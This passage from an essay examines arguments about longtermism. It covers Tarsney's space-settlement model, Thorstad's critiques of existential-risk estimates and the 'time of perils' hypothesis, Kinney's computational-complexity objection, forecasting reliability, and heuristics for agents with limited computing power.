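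Almost all of the larger figure comes from futures that combine settlement, a low r and simulated minds, which have a joint probability of 10⁻¹² under these minimums. The probability that the donation makes the difference between survival and extinction is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶ that the donation brings about the kind of future that supplies nearly all of its expected value.

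Tarsney is therefore uneasy that the case for longtermism, though it passes his test, may do so only for people willing to be fanatics. He suggests measuring the problem by discarding each option's most extreme outcomes, both best and worst, until the ranking changes. On cautious assumptions, discarding a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to make public health the better choice. For someone who thinks that $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten million, and that the favourable assumptions are each more likely than not, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more.

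There is no agreed way to make expected value reasoning ignore such small probabilities. Choices like Tarsney's example are borderline under the theory he has proposed for this purpose. The minimums are also open to dispute. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the simulated minds or of the very fast expansion might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but concedes that this is a matter of judgment. Someone who sided with the reviewer would lose the factor of 10¹¹ but keep the factor of 47.

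### High risk and a short future

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that reducing existential risk is usually less valuable when the risk is higher, although the opposite seems natural. Many people who want to reduce existential risk also believe that it is very high. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Thorstad's basic model, taken from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value v and every century the same extinction risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Removing all of this century's risk raises that value from 4v to 5v if the risk is 20% per century, and from 9v to 10v if it is 10%. The gain is v in both cases because a higher risk means more danger to remove but a shorter expected future to save. More generally, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth f × v, whatever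 the level of risk.

If the action instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism about the risk makes the action less valuable. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

Thorstad then tries assumptions more favorable to longtermism. With a risk of 20% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in the basic model. It is worth 0.5v if the value of each century grows in proportion to time, 4.5v if it grows with the square of time and 60.5v if it grows with the cube. With cubic growth and a risk of 0.2% per century, it is worth about 75 million v. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, which is far more than anyone knows how to do, is worth only about 0.56v at 20% risk without growth in value.

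Tarsney's model leads to a similar conclusion about such high risks. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.0022 per year, more than 16 times the rate at which his donation stops being worthwhile even if humanity settles space.

Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable, but denies that its value must far exceed that of everything else. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. In the basic model with a 20% risk, surviving this century is worth 5v, where v is the value of one century. At 6 billion healthy life-years per year, v is 6 × 10¹¹, so the spending would yield 30 million healthy life-years, or 30,000 per million dollars. That is three times Tarsney's figure for public health, though far less than Greaves and MacAskill obtain by assuming a much larger future.

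### A time of perils

All of this changes if the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. On this "time of perils" hypothesis, getting humanity through the next few centuries secures a very long future. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, depending on how long the perils last and how much risk remains afterwards.

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
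|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

Both conditions matter. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend with someone who faces the same daily chance all year. If both can expect a long and happy life if they survive, the first should spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

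Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a short time of perils and finds none convincing. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad finds few details on how this would make us safe. Some countries already hold more than 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would make survival at most twenty times as important to their decision-makers. The required fall in risk is far larger than that.

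Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that as societies get richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that in this model the danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mainly fear new technology. Safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend optimally, although each country has reason to leave the cost of global safety to others.

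The third reason is space settlement, which would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the combined natural risk at only one in 10,000 per century. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from hostile AI or an engineered pandemic, and settlements light years apart will not exist for millennia. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage the risks. People who expect such AI within decades will find this a serious omission.

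Inconclusive arguments for a time of perils do not make the hypothesis very improbable, and a modest probability is enough for expected value reasoning. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the 20% risk lasts two centuries and then falls to one in a million per century. If it did, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 16,000v, so this possibility adds 160v to the expected value. To keep the total below v, a sceptic would have to put the probability of such a future below about one in 18,000. Thorstad's discussion of wisdom, wealth and space does not support that much confidence. Because a 1% chance is not tiny, this reply is less open to the charge of fanaticism than Tarsney's minimums are, although any single donor still has only a minute chance of making the difference.

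Uncertainty about the risk can also make our estimate of it fall over time, even if the risk itself is constant. Suppose we think the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. Our estimate for the first century is about 10%. If humanity survives ten centuries, the high figure looks much less likely and our estimate falls to about 2%. Tarsney notes this effect in his own models. On its own, it supports longtermism less than the time of perils does, because if the risk is low in every century, there is little risk to remove in this one.

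### Three mistakes in estimating the stakes

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's estimate of the value of lowering extinction risk, on which Mogensen relies, assumes that Earth could support 10¹⁶ more lives over a billion years. Bostrom considers a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸). Thorstad objects that this is a reduction in the cumulative risk over the whole billion years, whereas people alive today mainly influence the risk in nearby centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries at a constant risk, the risk per century would have to be only about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than many longtermists' estimates for this century. The objection is much weaker if there is a time of perils, since a small reduction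 now would then lower the cumulative risk by nearly as much.

The second mistake is to ignore background risk, because people saved from one catastrophe may soon fall victim to another. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their models puts the cost at $18 to $50 per life-year. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for global health is about $100 per life-year.

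The third mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 and then decline. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without any catastrophe. MacAskill's estimate for a long future on Earth is far larger, at about 5 × 10¹⁶ people.

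Thorstad also revises Tarsney's model of space settlement. He supposes that colonists need 1,000 years to fill a new planet before their descendants move on to a star five light years away. Settlement then expands at 0.5% of the speed of light instead of 10%, and the donation beats public health only if r is below 0.0000145 per year. At r = 10⁻⁶, slower settlement reduces the donation's value from 47 million times that of public health to about 41,000 times. When Tarsney's uncertainty is included, with the same one-in-a-million probability, the ratio falls from 47 to 0.04. The donation can still beat public health, but only with more confidence in settlement and low risk, or if the possibility of simulated minds adds enough value.

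Ryan Greenblatt, replying on the EA Forum to Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, argued that a very large population is not vanishingly unlikely, because some people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and no group clearly opposes it. He also expects low fertility to end eventually, because people inclined to have many children will leave more descendants. Thorstad had already answered the point about fertility by noting that it is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that children only partly inherit their parents' attitudes to family size. He has no comparable answer on digital minds, and acknowledges that if their makers programmed them to value expansion, they might come much closer than humans to filling the available space.

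Mathers adds that Thorstad has probably not searched as hard for errors that make the estimates too low. Thorstad instead argues that if the estimates left out three factors this important, they may well leave out others, so we face the problem of cluelessness again, this time as uncertainty about the models.

### How many decisions longtermism covers

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that the best option is rarely one whose expected long-term benefits exceed the short-term effects of every alternative. He gives three reasons. The probability of a large lasting effect usually shrinks faster than the size of the effect grows, so huge effects add little to the expected value. Possible good and bad effects often cancel out, because the evidence about them is weak. And people may be unaware of the options that would do the most for the future.

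He concedes that the Space Guard Survey is probably an exception. From the 1990s, the United States paid $70 million for the survey, which has found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. Astronomers understand this danger well and can check their predictions.

In the 2025 discussion, a commenter called trammell replied that this concession concedes the main point. Any donor can give to asteroid monitoring, so if it beats the best global health charity, longtermism holds for every donation. Karthik Tadepalli objected that longtermists mostly fund work on AI, and that a defence based on asteroids does not apply to it. The reply was that asteroids are a deliberately cautious example, which proves the general point even for people who doubt the case for AI safety. Another participant, David T, objected to the example itself, arguing that asteroid monitoring may already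 have the money it needs and that, if AI is likely to cause a catastrophe soon, preventing an impact centuries from now achieves little.

The example is also weaker than Thorstad allows. He estimates that the survey costs about $7 per life saved, using his lowest estimate of 10¹³ future lives. He also assumes one large impact every 6,000 centuries and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction. On these figures, the survey saves about 1,700 lives in expectation by preventing extinction, at about $42,000 each. It would match bednets, at $4,500 per life, only if the future held nearly 10¹⁴ lives. With ten billion people per century and a 20% risk of extinction each century, the expected number is only 4 × 10¹⁰, and each life saved would cost about $10 million. The reply from trammell therefore succeeds against *The scope of longtermism*, which grants the value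 of the survey, but it depends on a future much larger than Thorstad's other two papers allow pessimists to expect.

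## What the computational argument adds and what it shares

The disputes over Tarsney's and Thorstad's models are about what the evidence supports. Kinney's objection would remain even if everyone agreed about the evidence, because people would still have to work out what their shared theory implies. His post overlaps with the arguments about cluelessness and nullifying events and with Thorstad's calculations, though it discusses none of them.

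### What unlimited computing power would solve

An agent with exactly our evidence and unlimited computing power could go through every case in a belief network of any size, so it would not face Kinney's problem. It could still be clueless about bednets. If the evidence leaves open how likely population growth is to do good, the agent could calculate what follows from each answer but not how much weight each deserves. It could also work out what Tarsney's model implies for every possible rate of nullifying events and still not know the actual rate, since, like us, it would have no records of million-year-old civilisations.

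| Author | What we lack | What would supply it | What follows while we lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinney | Computing power to work out what a theory implies | A tractable model, or a fast general algorithm if P = NP | Help people in danger now, and model future risks before paying to prevent them |
| Greaves | A way to weigh conflicting reasons about long-run effects | Evidence or principles that settle the weights | With imprecise probabilities, often neither option is better |
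| Tarsney | Knowledge of how long our effects will last | Evidence about nullifying events and space settlement | Longtermism survives, but perhaps only for people willing to be fanatics |
| Thorstad | Good evidence that existential risk will soon fall and stay low | A convincing case for a time of perils | Reducing existential risk is worth far less than many estimates suggest |

Unawareness falls somewhere between Kinney's problem and Greaves's. A computer without limits could list every possibility its language can describe, including many that nobody has thought of, but it would still need grounds for assigning them probabilities.

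Tarsney imagines an even more fortunate agent, one who knows the objective chance of every consequence of every action. This agent could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a good path, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. He concludes that if longtermism is false for us, it is because we are ignorant, not because we lack influence. Unlimited computing power would supply the theorems in that book, but many of the predictions would also require data we do not have.

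Tarsney's definition of probability already makes some room for Kinney's concern, because his "epistemic probabilities" depend on an agent's evidence and on their capacity to extract information from it. Suppose you will lose $100 if the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. The digit is mathematically fixed, but nobody can feasibly compute it, so a probability of 1/10 seems reasonable and paying $1 to avoid the bet is sensible. If the digit is a 3, you were right to pay even though the loss was impossible. Kinney's premise that we have no reason to prevent impossible harms is therefore doubtful if "reason" means a reason for someone with our abilities.

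However, standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one, so the 1/10 breaks its rules, and Tarsney does not say which rules should replace them. He lists bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited time, memory and computing power should reason, among the frameworks in which the challenge to longtermism still needs to be worked out. He suspects that longtermism may be harder to defend in these frameworks, because they may give less weight to tiny probabilities of huge payoffs.

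Logical induction, one candidate for such rules, came up in the comments under *Longtermism and Computational Complexity*. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed this algorithm, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove or refute them. Kinney admires it, but he worries that it would leave people free to give a catastrophe either zero or positive probability when they cannot feasibly compute which is right. Its guarantees mostly concern the long run, so they do little to settle a single belief that someone has to act on today.

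### Whether anyone faces the hard cases

Cooper's theorem matters most to people who would act on even a tiny probability of a large enough loss. One commenter asked why longtermists can't give every possible event a positive probability and then look for the more probable ones. Kinney replied that this approach leads to spending more and more on increasingly unlikely catastrophes, and that it cannot work if there is a continuum of possible events.

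The commenter answered that longtermists care about broad classes of events, such as human extinction from AI by 2100, just as election forecasters predict who will win, not where the winner will be standing at ten o'clock. Kinney pointed out that even a broad class can have probability zero. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, infinitely many of the possible sequences contain only finitely many heads, but the probability that the result is one of those sequences is zero. The example is correct, but it gives no reason to think that extinction has probability zero.

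Kinney acknowledges that longtermists' best response is to give all events positive probability, set limits on harms and costs, and hope that simulations are precise enough. Even then, estimating probabilities given evidence remains difficult, and this difficulty supports his argument better because it doesn't depend on fanaticism. But the result behind it is about the worst case. Every method fails on some networks, but some method may still work on a network describing pandemics. Kinney replies that the known shortcuts work where a network has few arrows, and that it would be strange if an event's badness guaranteed that it was in such a region. He is right that there is no guarantee, but longtermists only need a method that works for the risks they are considering.

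Another commenter objected that forecasters must already be using models they can compute, since they would otherwise get no answers. On this view, the theorem is irrelevant and the important question is whether the simple models predict well. Kinney answered that people reason well about familiar systems, as a tennis player does when returning a serve, but that someone who states a probability of catastrophe may contradict their other beliefs.

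For example, suppose a forecaster puts the chance of superhuman AI this century at 50%, the chance that people would then lose control of it at 20%, and the chance that this would lead to extinction at 10%. These imply a 1% chance of extinction by that route. If the forecaster recognises no other route but puts the overall chance of extinction from AI at 5%, at least one of the numbers has to change. Checking these numbers is quick, but checking whether hundreds of connected beliefs are coherent is itself NP-hard in general.

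This is a good reason to ask forecasters how they reached their numbers, but a weaker reason to dismiss the numbers, because nobody's beliefs are fully coherent and some people still forecast elections well. When a commenter suggested using a simple network for AI risk, Kinney agreed that one could build it but denied that it would justify a costly bet, because intelligent creatures and their interactions are too complex. Here he is objecting to the model's accuracy. Complexity theory adds an explanation of why accuracy is hard to improve, since each realistic detail may make the model harder to use.

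Tarsney estimates that donating $1 million raises the probability of human survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The time needed to compute an effect this small depends heavily on the method. At Kinney's sampling rate of one minute for an error of 0.05, separate simulations of the world with and without the donation would take about 10¹⁹ years to reduce the error to the size of the effect. A better design would run each simulation twice with the same random draws and count the cases in which the donation changes the outcome. At roughly 2,000 pairs a minute, the first such case would take about 50,000 years on average to appear. Tarsney needed only a few multiplications because he assumed that every hour of work on survival contributes equally, an assumption that no amount of computing can show to be true.

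### Whether near-term charity escapes

Kinney recommends returning to near-term charity because rescuing a drowning child does not depend on a difficult prediction. A commenter under his post objected that the argument also applies to the rescue. Someone who wants to do the most good has to compare all the consequences of rescuing the child with all those of walking past, and this comparison is no easier than the ones longtermists make. Another commenter thought the argument proves too much, since it would also make it intractable to determine whether a near-term project has any chance of achieving its intended outcome.

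Kinney replied that we should be sceptical about an event when it has never happened and nobody has a well-developed model of the process that would produce it, and that these conditions are more typical of long-term predictions. This sensible rule explains why we can trust that bednets prevent malaria, since charities have distributed them for years and researchers have measured the results. But the rule relies on experience, not complexity theory. If P equalled NP, the bednet records would be just as useful and an unprecedented catastrophe would be just as unfamiliar.

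The objection about total consequences is harder to answer. Greaves's bednet donor also knows the direct effects well and is clueless about the rest. Kinney could say that the duty to rescue a child doesn't depend on the sum of all later effects, and people who accept such a duty can follow his advice. A donor who ranks charities by total expected good cannot follow it without a reason to leave out the remote effects. If the reason is that nobody can compute them, longtermists can use it too. They could count the expected reduction in asteroid risk and leave out the effects on who will be born.

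The same commenter noted that some moral theories forbid any action with a non-zero probability of killing someone. Cooper's theorem applies more directly to these theories than to longtermism, because a person who follows such a rule must distinguish a zero probability from a tiny one. Longtermism as Greaves and MacAskill define it requires only comparing the available options, and a rough estimate is often enough for that.

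### Models, forecasts and speculation

Kinney mainly distrusts forecasts about AI. He quotes Toby Ord citing a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine learning researchers. On average, they gave a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2025. Kinney sees no reason to think that any of these researchers could have computed from their theories of intelligence whether such a system is possible.

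Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. In *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of the bioethics podcast *Bio(un)ethical*, he tells Pierson and Gibert that a forecast combines the truth, random noise, and the biases of the forecaster and their community. When a question is very hard and the forecasters all talk to one another, he expects noise and bias to account for almost all of the answer. Suppose you think a risk is one in 10,000, and a forecaster says one in ten. If the forecast deserves a tenth of the weight and your own estimate the rest, averaging on a logarithmic scale should move you to about one in 5,000. Averaging many forecasts reduces the noise but doesn't remove any bias the forecasters share.

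Averages are also a problem when the true figure may be tiny, because one high estimate can account for nearly all of the mean. If nine people say one in a million and the tenth says one in ten, the mean is about one in 100. Thorstad points out that published estimates of existential risk vary enormously, as his account predicts. He adds that the best forecasters have proved themselves over periods of up to about two years, which is little evidence that they can predict the next thousand years. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts that look more than a century ahead. In Philip Tetlock's study of political experts, accuracy fell towards chance within about five years but stayed above it.

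Thorstad uses "regression to the inscrutable" to describe a tendency to place more confidence in a risk when there is less evidence about it. Longtermists have studied asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change closely and found that each is unlikely to cause extinction, so they now expect most of the danger to come from AI and engineered pandemics. Whether this is a mistake depends on how they first estimated the total risk. Someone who gives five separate risks a 1% chance each and then rules out four should be left with a total of about 1%. Only someone with independent evidence that the total is 5% should assign all 5% to the remaining risk, and Thorstad knows of no such evidence.

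However, his scepticism does not by itself yield a low estimate. On an earlier podcast, *EA Critiques*, he was reluctant to give a figure but said his would be a couple of orders of magnitude lower than estimates such as Ord's one in six. He told Pierson and Gibert that his disagreement with effective altruists is entirely about prior probabilities. For pandemics he can appeal to a base rate, since he knows of only one mammal species that a pandemic has wiped out, a rat on a single island. There is no comparable record for advanced AI. If forecasts about it are mostly noise, people should stay close to their priors, but that doesn't settle whether those priors should be one in ten or one in 1,000.

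Kinney and Thorstad also differ about what should replace forecasts. Kinney wants tractable models, checked against data, that produce probabilities. Thorstad thinks that precise probabilities become less appropriate as uncertainty grows, and he notes that governments and oil companies often plan for the distant future with scenarios instead. A tractable model will not meet his objection if its inputs are guesses.

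In 2022, Kinney saw no data-supported model of an AI catastrophe and wrote that nobody knew whether a superintelligence able to threaten humanity was physically possible. A commenter suggested that copying the brain of a genius such as John von Neumann and running the copy faster would at least show that superhuman intelligence is possible. Kinney answered that some conceivable things, such as travelling faster than light, break the laws of physics.

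Events since then have weakened part of this position. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Aaronson describes are direct evidence that, at least in some areas of mathematics, AI can succeed where experts have failed for decades, so the case no longer rests on surveys and thought experiments. This makes very capable AI much harder to dismiss as merely conceivable. The proofs do not provide the model of catastrophe that Kinney wanted, which would also need data on how often capable systems act against people's intentions and how well people can stop them.

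### What agents with limited computing power should do

If nobody can carry out the calculations that expected value requires, we can either change the standard of rationality to suit limited agents or keep the standard and accept that people fall short of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories in this way. Herbert Simon's "satisficing", or choosing an option that is good enough, changes the standard, as does Kinney's requirement that a maxim give efficient answers. A longtermist can instead keep expected value as the measure of a good choice and look for practical procedures that do reasonably well by it.

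Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, develop a position of this second kind. Even mundane decisions may greatly affect the distant future, and cluelessness about these effects could leave us unable to decide or make deciding far too demanding. In response, they distinguish the rationality of a choice from the rationality of the procedure that produces it. They argue that simple rules that ignore most long-term effects can be rational procedures, because they lead to effective decisions with a reasonable amount of time and effort.

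Heuristics suit Kinney's problem because a rule that ignores most of a belief network avoids most of the computation. But *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* asks why a rule that has worked on local problems should also work at the scale longtermists care about. People can learn from experience that keeping promises usually turns out well over months or years, but they have no experience of effects over a million years. A donor who doubts the long-run value of bednets therefore has the same grounds for doubting the long-run value of such a rule.

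Another proposal is robust satisficing, which means choosing an option that does acceptably well across a wide range of scenarios. Suppose one project gains 100 lives in one scenario and loses 50 in another, while a second project gains 20 in both. If a gain of ten is good enough, only the second project passes in both scenarios, and we can judge this without estimating how likely each scenario is. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, discuss two challenges to this approach. The first is that it may seem plausible only because we tacitly use probabilities, for instance when we decide which scenarios to include. The second is that it is not obvious why we should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the best robust option. Kinney is open to something similar to robust satisficing. When a commenter suggested promoting resilience instead of predicting particular disasters,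 he agreed that society could do much more of this without making specific predictions.

A later argument goes beyond Kinney's by considering whether longtermists could choose the best plan even if they had perfect probabilities. It models the future as a decision process in which an agent acts repeatedly, sees only part of the world and has no final deadline. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 2003 that for such processes it is undecidable whether any plan has an expected value above a given threshold. This is worse than being NP-hard, because no algorithm can always answer correctly, however long it runs. Comparing two interventions is at least as hard. If one intervention leads into such a process and the other yields exactly the threshold value, anyone who could tell which is better could also answer the threshold question.

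This result is also less damaging than it looks. Suppose that each year is worth between zero and one unit and counts for 1% less than the year before. Everything after the first thousand years adds at most 0.0043 units, out of a possible 100. If two interventions differ by at least 0.01 units, a calculation covering those thousand years can show which is better. The cases that no algorithm can settle are those in which the values might be exactly equal, much as Cooper's theorem is about probabilities that might be exactly zero. Tarsney's nullifying events act as a discount rate of this kind, so they make the comparison computable in principle. With a rate of one in a million per year, however, the calculation would have to cover millions of years, and searching through all the possible plans would be hopeless in practice.

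The argument's author accepts that a project to deflect one known asteroid may avoid the difficulty, since it has a deadline and anyone can see whether it has worked. The author thinks making AI safe does not avoid it, because nobody knows when the dangerous period will end or how to verify that a system is safe. A reader objected that almost every real decision involves partial information, and asked what could justify public action better than expected value does. The author had no answer, but still considered distributing bednets sensible.
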